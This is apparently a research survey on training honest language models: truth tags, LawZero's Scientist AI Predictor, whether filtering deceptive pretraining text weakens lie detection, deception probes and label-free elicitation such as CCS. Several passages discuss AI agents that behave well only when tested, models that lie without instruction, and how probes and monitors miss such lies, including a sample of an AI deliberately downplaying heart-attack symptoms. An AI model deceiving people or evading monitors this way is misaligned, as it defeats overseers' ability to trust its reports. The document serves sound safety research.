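These experiments tested control over topics and styles, so they don't show whether any combination of the 844 labels would make the model truthful. That would depend on whether Gemma has a feature that follows truth across many subjects. A feature for "encyclopedia article" might look similar but would not help against a false statement in an encyclopedic style. The separate route also protects a setting only when the developer supplies it. Otherwise, the model predicts the labels for the next segment from the text so far, and a deceptive context can still influence that prediction.

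### Who decides what is true?

All of these methods pass the hard question on to the tagger. Suppose that 20 of every 100 statements in a corpus are false, and that the tagger wrongly marks 5% of the true ones as false. The results depend on how many falsehoods it catches:

| Falsehoods the tagger catches | False statements tagged true | True statements tagged true | False share of text tagged true |
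|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 76 | 2.6% |
| 90% of one half, none of the other half | 11 | 76 | 12.6% |
| None | 20 | 76 | 20.8% |

In the first row, the true tag divides the odds of a falsehood by 9.5, which would offset about 2.3β of reward for lying if the model imitated the tagged text exactly. In the last row, the tagger makes the same error that produced every false statement, so it tags them all as true. The text it tags as true is slightly less accurate than the whole corpus, and everything it tags as false is true. A filter using the same tagger would delete four true statements and keep all the false ones.

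The middle row is probably the most realistic. A tagger catches most careless errors but misses the misconceptions it shares, which make up 10 of the 11 remaining falsehoods. Tagging makes these misconceptions worse in one respect, because it labels them as verified. In experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, models absorbed false definitions from a mostly reliable source more readily than true ones from an unreliable source.

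A model learns what a tag means only from the text that appears with it, so a truth tag could acquire an unintended meaning. If most of the text tagged true comes from reference works, the model may learn to associate the tag with a formal style. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) addresses a similar risk in fine-tuning. It trains a model to write documents that agree with a fact in a marked part of the prompt, and it includes some true facts in the training set so that the marker does not become a sign of falsehood.

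One possible kind of tagger is a small model that scores web pages. *TRACE* (2025) describes a model with about 1 billion parameters that gives an article a reliability score between 0.1 and 1. Its developers kept the sources in the training and test sets separate so that it would have to rely on an article's content rather than on memorized website scores, but it could still learn to give higher scores to articles with a sober tone.

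Another option is to use published ratings of news outlets. People produce these ratings, but they judge publishers, not a model's answers. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and warns that they are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It treats them as one professional standard, not as the truth about any outlet. An outlet's rating is also weak evidence about any particular sentence, since any newspaper, good or bad, can print both true and false statements.

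Whoever controls the labels can influence the model. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels between sources and left the evidence unchanged. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence or their decisions to look for more evidence changed in the direction expected from the new labels. Those labels were in the prompt, but the same risk applies to a pretraining corpus if an outsider can get unreliable pages rated as reliable.

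Two further signals need no human labels of honesty. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) scores the claims in an answer by their agreement with reference texts or by the model's confidence in them. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, combined the two to train a model that accepts a requested level of accuracy, which works much like a tag. They asked Mistral-7B to write biographies and used GPT-4 to break these into single facts. They then had Mistral classify each fact as true or false, and removed the facts in which it had the least confidence until Wikipedia supported the required share of the rest. They fine-tuned Mistral on the edited biographies, with the required share stated in the prompt.

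This experiment did measure truthfulness. The table shows how often a biography of someone outside the training set met the target:

| Share of facts that must be correct | No request | Request without training | Request after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Asking the model for accuracy did not help until training had taught it what the request meant. After training, the model did best on the strictest target. Each row uses a different request, and the model may have left out many more doubtful details when asked for complete accuracy. Even then, more than three-quarters of the biographies contained at least one fact that Wikipedia did not support. The study covers one small model and one kind of writing, and it added the control in fine-tuning, when tags have usually worked less well than in pretraining.

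A tag based on reference texts trains a model to write what those texts support, even when it has good reason to think they are wrong, which makes it less honest. The tag may also encourage the model to make up answers it doesn't know, because reference works seldom include admissions of ignorance. A tag based on the model's own confidence is closer to honesty, since it marks what the model believes. But pretraining data has to be tagged before the model exists, so the confidence must come from an earlier model. The new model would then learn to report what the earlier one believed, including any mistakes it could otherwise have avoided.

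## Can training text be recast as claims rather than facts?

A developer can record almost any text as something that somebody said, and the record will be true even if the statement is false. Tagging text as true or false requires someone to judge it before training, which this method mostly avoids. The model then has to work out for itself which claims to believe. There are arguments that the model will succeed, but apparently no experiments have tested this yet.

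*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes recasting training text as claims rather than facts. The proposal is part of the Scientist AI, a design that LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is developing. The design's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It does not chat or continue text.

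Before training, a step called epistemic contextualization turns raw text into communication acts, which record that a particular source said something, where and when, and factual records, which record that something is so. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven statements become factual records, and almost everything else becomes a communication act. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can become a true record that someone said hello. The Predictor also uses factual form for hypotheses, whose truth nobody has observed and whose probability it must estimate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the raw data would be the same as for current models and only its presentation would change.

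### One advertisement, recorded three ways

Suppose a web page advertises a herbal supplement with the sentence "This supplement cures migraines", and the claim is false.

| Method | What the model trains on | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | "This supplement cures migraines." | Nothing |
| Truth tag | The same sentence, with a label that marks it as false | Whether the supplement works |
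| Communication act | "The seller's website claimed on 3 March 2024 that this supplement cures migraines." | Who made the claim, where and when |

Ordinary pretraining on an advertisement for a useless supplement teaches the model to repeat the advertisement's claims, at least when it writes advertisements. Tagging the text helps only if the tagger knows that the supplement is useless. A communication act, which records only that the advertisement made the claims, is accurate whether or not anyone knows this. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example that Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, although it does not.

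Someone must still judge which records are true enough to be written as facts. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Neither is a single measurement or a mathematical proof, so someone has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. A mistake could do a lot of damage, since the Predictor treats factual records as certain. But far fewer statements need this judgement than under truth tagging, and a cautious developer can leave the doubtful ones as communication acts.

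### How the Predictor could tell that the claim is false

Training rewards the Predictor for explaining the records. When a record contains someone's claim that X, the design requires the explanation to include whether X is true. The truth of X is a latent variable, which the data does not show directly. A second component, the Explainer, can propose other latent variables, such as whether the seller ever tested the supplement.

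Let A be the record of the advertisement and T the hypothesis that the supplement works. The probability of the record is then

$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(A\mid T)+P(\text{not }T)\,P(A\mid \text{not }T)$$

To predict the advertisement well, the Predictor needs a good estimate of each term, including P(T). Training can therefore improve its estimate of whether the supplement works, even if no factual record mentions the supplement. Bayes' rule gives the effect of seeing the advertisement:

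$$\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(\text{not }T\mid A)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}\times\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(A\mid\text{not }T)}$$

Suppose 5% of such supplements work, and sellers advertise a cure 90% of the time when the supplement works and 60% of the time when it does not. An advertisement multiplies the odds that the supplement works by 1.5, which raises the probability from 5% to about 7%. Suppose the data also includes trial measurements, presented as facts, that show no benefit over a placebo. If that result occurs 10% of the time for a supplement that works and 90% of the time for one that does not, the probability falls to about 0.9%. The Predictor can therefore be almost certain that the seller's claim is false while being certain that the seller made it.

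Repetition is harder to handle. If ten sellers independently made the same claim and there were no trial, the probability would rise to 75%, but if nine of them had copied the first, it would stay at 7% because the copies would add no evidence. The Predictor therefore has to learn which sources depend on one another. The names and dates in the records should help.

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. They think each contextualized copy would only improve the model's understanding of the people who say so. That is plausible for the shape of the Earth, because much other evidence contradicts the claim. A false story that no measurement contradicts would be more dangerous, especially if its authors hid that they were working together. Krestnikov's small transformers showed no general preference for the truth over a consistent false rule,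 although they were trained to predict text, not to explain who had said what.

Berglund and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging, because their model learned which of two news sources to rely on from ordinary next-token training. But if the text were recast without changing the training objective, the model would still learn to write the advertisement's words, with the seller's name added before them.

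### Why the Predictor is supposed to be honest

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data. It starts with a prior, P₀, which gives more weight to simpler causal explanations of the world, and updates it on the dataset of n records, Dₙ:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here y is the statement in question and x is the context. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor's answer matches this posterior for every query, and positive otherwise.

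Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest to the extent that its answers approximate the posterior and do not depend on their effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data is poor. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, a Predictor that faithfully reported a badly mistaken estimate of the posterior would also be honest, but it would fall short of Bengio and colleagues' definition.

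Unlike RLHF, the Scientist AI's training does not reward answers that please people, so it gives the Predictor no incentive to flatter users. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on what happened after deployment. LawZero explains the danger with the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A model rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to do the same if its forecasts affect events.

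The Predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own answers. These questions are hypothetical during training, and what happens later does not affect that training run. Developers may add the observed outcomes to the data for a later run as ordinary records.

Removing the incentive to please people removes one cause of lying, but it does not make the answers accurate. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many statements, so the Predictor has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough computation, the Predictor will rarely be confident about a statement when the posterior is not. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask it, and whether it will is the main practical uncertainty.

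### What ties factual form to the world?

Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data would be communication acts. The Predictor's training data might include very few factual records about history or politics, so "X is true" could come to mean something like "reputable people say X". Its answers would then describe accepted opinion rather than the facts users asked about.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the latent variables give the Predictor practice with factual form in every subject where people make claims. They also expect facts to be the simplest explanation of the data as a whole. If a chemical is poisonous, that one fact helps explain laboratory readings, warning labels and hospital reports in many languages. A model based only on what people say would need a separate explanation for each. If the Predictor gave "poisonous" another meaning, it might fit some of the records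 but would probably fit the rest badly, which would raise the training loss.

This argument is strongest where measurements sometimes contradict accepted opinion. Medical trials, for example, can contradict textbook recommendations, so "true" and "reputable people say so" lead to different predictions. For the motives of a long-dead king, the two might predict the surviving records about equally well. Bengio and colleagues accept that their argument rests on assumptions that need testing. They suggest checking whether the Predictor's answers change appropriately when a question changes from what is true to what someone said, and whether they stay the same when the question is reworded or translated. A good test case would be a popular misconception, where the Predictor should give a high probability to many people believing it and a low probability to the misconception itself.

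Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false at all. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization doesn't take a side, because it records only that a particular person made the statement, and everyone can agree on whether they did. They do not promise that the Predictor will discover moral truths, and their accuracy claims cover only statements with a definite answer.

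That solves how to store the claim, but not how to answer someone who asks whether a policy is unfair. According to LawZero, the Predictor could estimate whether an action violates a particular moral principle, so the user or developer would have to say which principle to apply.

### Knowledge the model cannot put into words

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report information that it contains but its answers may not reveal. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says this is difficult partly because training normally needs examples of whatever we later want to ask about, and there may be none for hidden causes. He proposes having the model express its latent variables in ordinary language, the same language it uses for the data.

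The Predictor can give a probability directly, or it can estimate how likely each of the Explainer's proposed statements is, such as "the seller tested the supplement", and combine the results. In the second case, the statements help determine the answer. If a plausible explanation did not support its conclusion, the probabilities would be inconsistent, which training penalises.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve ELK. The model could hold beliefs in a form it cannot express in words. It might also contain a hidden process that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter most for safety. Friedl and colleagues say that their impossibility theorem covers this design too.

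Bengio and colleagues argue that the design can be safe anyway, because causing serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. Their main theorem concerns a Predictor whose answers pass through a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the Predictor itself expects to raise the risk of a specified harm too much. The theorem puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

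$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

Before training begins, some share of the Predictors at each level of training loss is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C limits how much training can increase it. To show how small R might be, the paper uses the example of a mental-health chatbot that can cause severe harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

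The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and in practice they often would not be. A Predictor that confused "true" with "widely believed" could make thousands of related errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that few such confusions would happen to favour a particular harm, but nobody can directly calculate C or R for a real system. The theorem also covers only the harms designers specify. A Predictor that repeated common misconceptions could count as safe and still be a poor source of honest answers.

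### What exists so far

*Safety from Honesty* sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm and leaves experiments to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales. As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page showed no experiment on contextualization. The experimental paper listed there is about whether language models can detect changes to their own activations. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

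*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides some independent evidence about whether language models can reason consistently with latent variables. Potash tested seven existing models, none trained as a Scientist AI. In one type of problem, the models saw several news sources' track records and their reports about a claim. Potash asked separately how likely the claim was, how likely it was that a source was careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source were careful or careless. The last two sets of answers should combine to give the first.

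The average gap was less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models were almost exact on artificial problems that stated every number. They did worse when they had to combine several linked claims using only verbal descriptions of how reliable the sources were. On those problems, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was large enough to turn a 50% probability into 69%.

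Less consistent answers also tended to be less accurate, so training a model to be consistent might make it more accurate. But even when GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were nearly consistent, its average error was about as large as answering 56% when the correct probability was 50%. Some error was unavoidable because words like "usually" don't specify an exact probability.

Even a successful Predictor could not directly replace an ordinary reference model, because a KL penalty uses the probability of a piece of text, while the Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues explain how to recover next-token predictions from the Predictor, but these would again describe what people write, including lies. A developer could instead use the Predictor to select answers that are probably true, then fine-tune an ordinary model on them.

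Bengio and colleagues propose training the Predictor from scratch, but they also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. Fine-tuning would take much less compute to test whether a model can learn the difference between "this is true" and "someone said this".

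## Does removing deception remove the ability to detect it?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether removing deception from pretraining data weakens a model's ability to detect it. The nearest evidence comes from toxic language, where heavy filtering made models less toxic but somewhat worse at spotting toxicity, while light filtering had no clear downside. These results may not apply to deception, since the wording of a lie seldom reveals it, which makes lies harder to spot than insults. The answer matters to developers who want an honest reference model that can also help check other AI systems for deception.

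### Four abilities

A good fraud investigator knows how people cheat, can recognise a forged invoice, and could write one but doesn't. A language model can have some of these abilities without the others, and deleting deceptive documents from its pretraining data probably affects each differently.

| Ability | Where a model probably learns it | Likely effect of deleting deceptive documents | A way to test it |
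|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that people deceive | News, court judgments, novels | Small, unless the filter also deletes text about deception | Ask how a pyramid scheme works |
| Recognising a deceptive text | Facts, knowledge of people's motives, and lies that someone has exposed | Unclear | Mix lies with sincere statements and ask which are lies |
| Producing a deceptive text | Almost any text that teaches what is true and what people believe | Small | Tell the model to mislead someone |
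| Being disposed to produce one | How often speakers in similar contexts deceive | Probably a reduction | Give the model a reason to lie without asking it to |

The KL penalty acts on the model's disposition to lie, because π_ref determines how likely the reference model is to lie in a given context. A developer would like to reduce that probability without losing the model's ability to recognise lies.

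By Bayes' rule, a feature of a text is evidence of deception only if it is more common in deceptive texts than in honest ones. Suppose 10% of hotel reviews are fake, and that 10% of the fake ones but only 1% of the genuine ones open with the hotel's full name. A review that opens this way has a 53% chance of being fake. A model trained only on genuine reviews can learn the 1% but not the 10%, so it can identify the opening only as slightly unusual. It can still flag text that an honest person would hardly ever write, which may be enough to catch a crude scam but not a careful fake that resembles an honest review.

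However, reading fake reviews doesn't necessarily teach a model the missing figure either. Ordinary web pages don't mark fake reviews as fake, so the model may just learn that guests write such things. It can learn more from a newspaper investigation that quotes the fakes and identifies who paid for them. Deleting the investigation might therefore do a lot of harm to the model's ability to recognize fake reviews, even if deleting the reviews themselves might do little.

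### What happened with toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested toxicity filters on models with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They scored documents with Perspective, a classifier for insults, threats and obscenity, and deleted every document above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which deleted the least toxic documents. The table gives their results for C4, a public collection of web pages, as percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4.

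| Filter | Documents kept | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

The researchers tested identification by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples and then giving it new ones. The loss at the strictest threshold therefore remained even after this training. They did not test prompting, but suspected that the results would be similar.

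Most of that loss came from the harder tests. On one set of adversarial examples, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The strictest filter also had a smaller effect on the Pile, a more varied collection of text, where identification fell by 2.7%.

The smaller differences could be noise, because Longpre and colleagues trained each model once and report two scores for unfiltered C4 on the same dataset, 91.2 in the comparison of toxicity filters and 93.1 in a comparison of quality filters. The 5.2% loss is harder to dismiss as noise. It also doesn't seem to come simply from having less text, since a quality filter that deleted more than half of C4 improved identification by 1.8%.

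The strictest filter would be somewhat useful in a reference model. On prompts about gender, race and religion, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 3.9% to 1.2%, which would offset about 1.2β of extra reward for toxicity.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the reverse. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive text. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice.

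They tested detection by giving the model four worked examples, then asking it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text, although the paper shows this only as a graph. The versions with more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. That probably explains little of the improvement, because their average score on eight general tests stayed at 51% or 52%.

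The researchers also trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between words. On average, these probes separated toxic from harmless statements slightly better in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on none. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The more useful change was an increase in the number of heads whose probes separated the two very well.

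A small artificial experiment suggests why. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let some of them overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap of a feature i as

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a vector of length one that gives a feature's direction in the network. A value of 0 means that the feature has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares its direction completely with another. When the researchers trained tiny transformers on 12 features with only four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped more than common ones, and the overlap shrank as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity is rare in the data, it may overlap with something unrelated, so suppressing it damages the unrelated feature too.

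To suppress toxicity, the researchers used steering, which shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model wrote. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the model's continuations of ToxiGen prompts.

| Pretraining data | No correction | Weak steering | Strong steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
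| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before steering and less toxic after it. Weak steering hardly affected its ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering damaged that ability more than it did in the clean model. The benefit of steering shrank once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

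The first column matters for a reference model because a KL penalty towards the uncorrected 4chan model would preserve more toxic behaviour than a penalty towards the clean model. The developer would have to correct the model before using it as the reference, or apply the steering whenever they calculated its probabilities.

### Where the toxicity studies disagree

Longpre's and Li's teams both found that models trained on a larger amount of toxic text were better at recognising toxicity, but also produced more of it unless corrected. One team tested recognition after fine-tuning and the other tested it with prompts, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the testing method.

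The two studies disagree about the drawbacks of filtering. Longpre and colleagues describe a trade-off between detecting toxicity and not producing it, although they suggest that developers favour detection in pretraining and reduce toxic output later. Li and colleagues tried this and found that the trade-off could disappear. The strictest filter in Longpre's study also lowered scores on general question answering by 2.7%, whereas changing the share of 4chan text in Li's study hardly affected general ability.

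*Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, a 2023 NVIDIA study by Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, compared language models trained with toxic text kept, filtered out or tagged. The filter replaced the most toxic 4% of passages with clean ones, so every model trained on the same number of passages. The tags were short instructions, such as "This is a non-toxic post", placed before many of the clearly toxic or harmless passages. The researchers tested detection by giving each model 32 examples in the prompt and asking it to judge, for instance, whether a post was offensive.

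The table covers their largest models, which had 8.3 billion parameters. The detection score is the chance that a model rates an offensive post above a harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Toxic text in pretraining | Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 tries | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 35% | 54.7% |
| Filtered out and replaced | 28% | 61.0% |
| Tagged | 11%, with a non-toxic tag before the prompt | 61.7% |

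Here filtering improved detection. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that the filtered model assigned lower probability to toxic sentences, which fits the idea that a model can flag text an ordinary writer would hardly ever produce. The tagged model did slightly better at detection and much better at avoiding toxicity.

These detection scores are low, though. Smaller models in the same study scored between 49.5% and 57.2%, with no consistent order among the methods. In another comparison, deleting toxic documents without replacing them reduced detection by 8%. That model had 357 million parameters, and models of similar size did little better than guessing, so the drop may be due to chance.

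Together, the studies give little reason to worry about a filter that deletes only the worst few percent of toxic text. The clearest loss came when Longpre and colleagues deleted 39% of the documents, including many that were only mildly toxic or not toxic at all.

### Why lies may be different

Some lies, unlike most insults, can't be recognized from their wording. In an example from Velutharambath and colleagues, someone writes that the Colosseum is an ancient amphitheatre in Rome and that their family owns a secret passage leading to it. The first claim is true and the second is almost certainly invented, but both are written in the same plain style. To doubt the second, a reader has to know something about who owns ancient monuments and why people boast.

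The same applies to more harmful lies. To check a company's announcement that its new drug caused no serious side effects, a model must have learned what happened in the trial. It must also have learned that the company would lose money by admitting to problems, or it could not tell a lie from an honest mistake. It can learn both from accurate text such as trial reports and business news, which a filter for deceptive documents should leave alone. In this respect, filtering out lies may harm detection less than filtering out insults.

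Adding lies to the data may also help less than adding 4chan posts did, because a successful lie looks like an ordinary statement, whereas abuse is usually visible in the post itself. The benefit Li and colleagues found might appear only if something in the text revealed which statements were lies.

Wording can still provide weak clues, and a model would need many varied examples to learn them. Velutharambath and colleagues describe research in which liars from individualistic cultures used fewer first-person pronouns than truthful people, while liars from collectivist cultures used more. Lies are also harder to spot when there are few of them. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to classify personal statements that mixed truth with invention. The statements it classified correctly averaged 5.3 lies, compared with 4.4 in those it got wrong. A filter that deletes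 obvious scams but misses subtle lies would leave a model with the least useful examples for learning to detect deception.

Researchers have some of the material needed to study this question. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that about 0.16% of the Pile consists of documents from a corporate fraud case, and calls the link between such data and deceptive behaviour a research opportunity. Longpre and colleagues trained a model without the Pile's "social" sources, which include emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. They tested the model on toxicity and question answering, but not on deception.

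### Would filtered models be worse monitors?

Filtering out text about misaligned AI carries a different risk, because most of that text describes deception without being deceptive. Suppose a developer asks a model to check the logs of an AI agent that behaves well only when it seems to be under test. A model that has never read about such behaviour may dismiss the pattern as random variation instead of recognising it.

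Tice and colleagues, who ran the main experiment on this kind of filtering, do not expect to recommend it. In a discussion of their results, they predicted that it would greatly reduce a model's understanding of AI. This could make the model less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers and the public about the risks. A commenter worried that filtering could also hurt later training, because rewards are never perfect and a model that knows how they can go wrong may be better able to learn what its developers intended.

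The filter is meant to make deception less likely by default, and it need not keep the model ignorant. A capable model could work out for itself that an AI might deceive people. But the monitor has to recognise deception in a long log, which is much harder than working out that deception is possible.

Researchers could test this worry by comparing how well the filtered and unfiltered models from that experiment identify which logs in a shared set show sabotage. Both models have only 6.9 billion parameters, so they might do too badly for the comparison to be informative.

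Filtering may not be necessary, since Tice and colleagues improved their models' choices by adding good examples to unfiltered text. A developer who still wants to limit the effect of deceptive text has several ways to preserve the ability to detect it.

One option is to keep deceptive text and tag it as deceptive, which gives the model information that the raw text lacks. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues wrote to define their quarantine token explain the deception in detail. In one, a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm asks for advice, and the AI recommends rest, ice and ibuprofen. A researcher's note then explains that the answer deliberately plays down signs of a possible heart attack. Thousands of such pairs might teach a model to recognise misleading advice. But the team tested only how the model itself behaved, not whether it could detect deception, and the token did not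 fully contain the bad behaviour.

Another is to use a separate detector, such as a probe on the monitored model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B as it processed the same factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. The standard probe averaged 68.9% and the best single probe 72.1%, where guessing would score 50%. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 79.7%. On a dataset that pressures the model to lie about facts it knows, the standard probe scored 37.4%, worse than guessing.

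Detectors also tend to do best on the least worrying lies. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) was almost perfect when the model had instructions to lie. It caught 9% of the lies that an 8-billion-parameter model told without instructions and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model, although these uninstructed lies were also subtler. *Did you lie?* (2026) similarly found that detectors transferred poorly to 13 models that researchers had trained to lie.

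Filtering the reference model's data may also weaken a probe, which can read only what that model represents. Li and colleagues found that toxicity was easier to read in a model trained on more toxic text, and the same may be true of deception. A second language model trained on unfiltered text would avoid this problem, but developers would then need some assurance that it reports its findings honestly.

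The simplest option is to describe likely kinds of deception in the monitor's prompt. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* could use facts from a prompt, but reading a fact is easier than learning to notice a subtle pattern. Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered model still performed worse than less filtered ones after fine-tuning on labelled examples, and a prompt can hold far fewer examples. A prompt also covers only the kinds of deception that the developer has thought of.

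### The experiment that is missing

The direct test would compare models that differ only in how their training data treats deception. Tice and colleagues provide a useful template, because they replaced the documents their filter removed and so kept the amount of training the same. A deception study would need at least four versions:

- one with deceptive documents left in and unmarked;
- one with those documents replaced by honest text;
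- one with the same documents tagged as deceptive;
- one that keeps the deceptive documents but removes text that explains or exposes deception.

The last version would show whether recognition comes from reading lies or from reading about them.

Existing classifiers cannot reliably find the deceptive documents, so the researchers would have to create some. They could invent companies and products, then have a language model write an honest and a deceptive text about each product in the same format. Neutral documents elsewhere in the data could state the facts about half of the products. A model that caught lies only about those products would be relying on facts, while one that also caught lies about the others must have learned something about motives or style. All four versions would still contain ordinary lies from the web, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of removing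 deception completely.

To measure lying, the researchers could put the invented products in a simulated shop like the one Liang and colleagues used. The detection test should include sincere mistakes as well as lies and true statements, because otherwise a model could score well by marking every false statement as a lie. The researchers should test each model by prompting it, by fine-tuning it and by using a probe, since the toxicity studies used different methods and reached different conclusions.

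The test should also include lies that models tell of their own accord. *Telling FIBS* (2026) collected falsehoods from social deception games, from conversations that pressed a model to abandon a correct answer, and from models speaking as a persona. A judge model then labelled each statement as truthful, untruthful, ambiguous or impossible to verify. By an informal estimate, this check cut the share of wrong labels from around 6% to under 2%. Wrong labels could hide a small difference between the models.

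Finding such a difference would take a large test. If removing deceptive text lowered detection from 75% to 72%, the researchers would need about 3,400 test items per model for an 80% chance of finding the drop. They would also need to train each version several times, because two training runs on the same data can give different results.

Training four versions three times each would take 12 runs. At the model size Li and colleagues used, each run takes up to 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, so all 12 would take up to about 2,300 chip-hours. At the size and cost of the runs in *Alignment Pretraining*, they would cost about $420,000. The smaller runs would be cheaper, but models with a billion parameters may be unable to detect lies whatever they have read. In that case, finding no difference between the versions would be weak evidence about larger models.

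## How are beliefs elicited without labels?

A developer can also leave the pretraining data alone and try to find out what the finished model believes. Label-free elicitation searches for the set of answers that fit together best, judged by the model's own activations or predictions. On small benchmarks, a model trained on those answers does about as well as one trained on the correct ones. But much simpler techniques do nearly as well, and the main theory of why answers that fit together should be true depends on strong assumptions.

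Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible sets of answers. An elicitation method can discard the sets that contradict themselves and rank the rest by how likely the model considers each answer given the others. If the model believes that a town is on the coast, it should also consider a harbour likely, so a set that accepts the first claim and rejects the second ranks lower.

### Reading beliefs from activations

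*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work by introducing contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe on a model's internal activations rather than its output, so it might find the right answer even when the output is false.

The method needs each question written out twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one version in each of these contrast pairs is true. The researchers run the model on both versions and record its activations, usually on the last token. They then subtract the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and do the same for the "no" activations. Without this normalisation, a probe could separate the two groups just by detecting the word "yes".

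The probe gives each version a score between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the version is true. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

$$L=\big[p(\text{yes})-(1-p(\text{no}))\big]^2+\min\big(p(\text{yes}),\,p(\text{no})\big)^2$$

The first term penalises scores that do not add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that will not commit itself. Some examples show how they work together:

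| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss needs both a consistency term and a confidence term, because a probe could satisfy the first by scoring everything 0.5 and the second by scoring everything 0.

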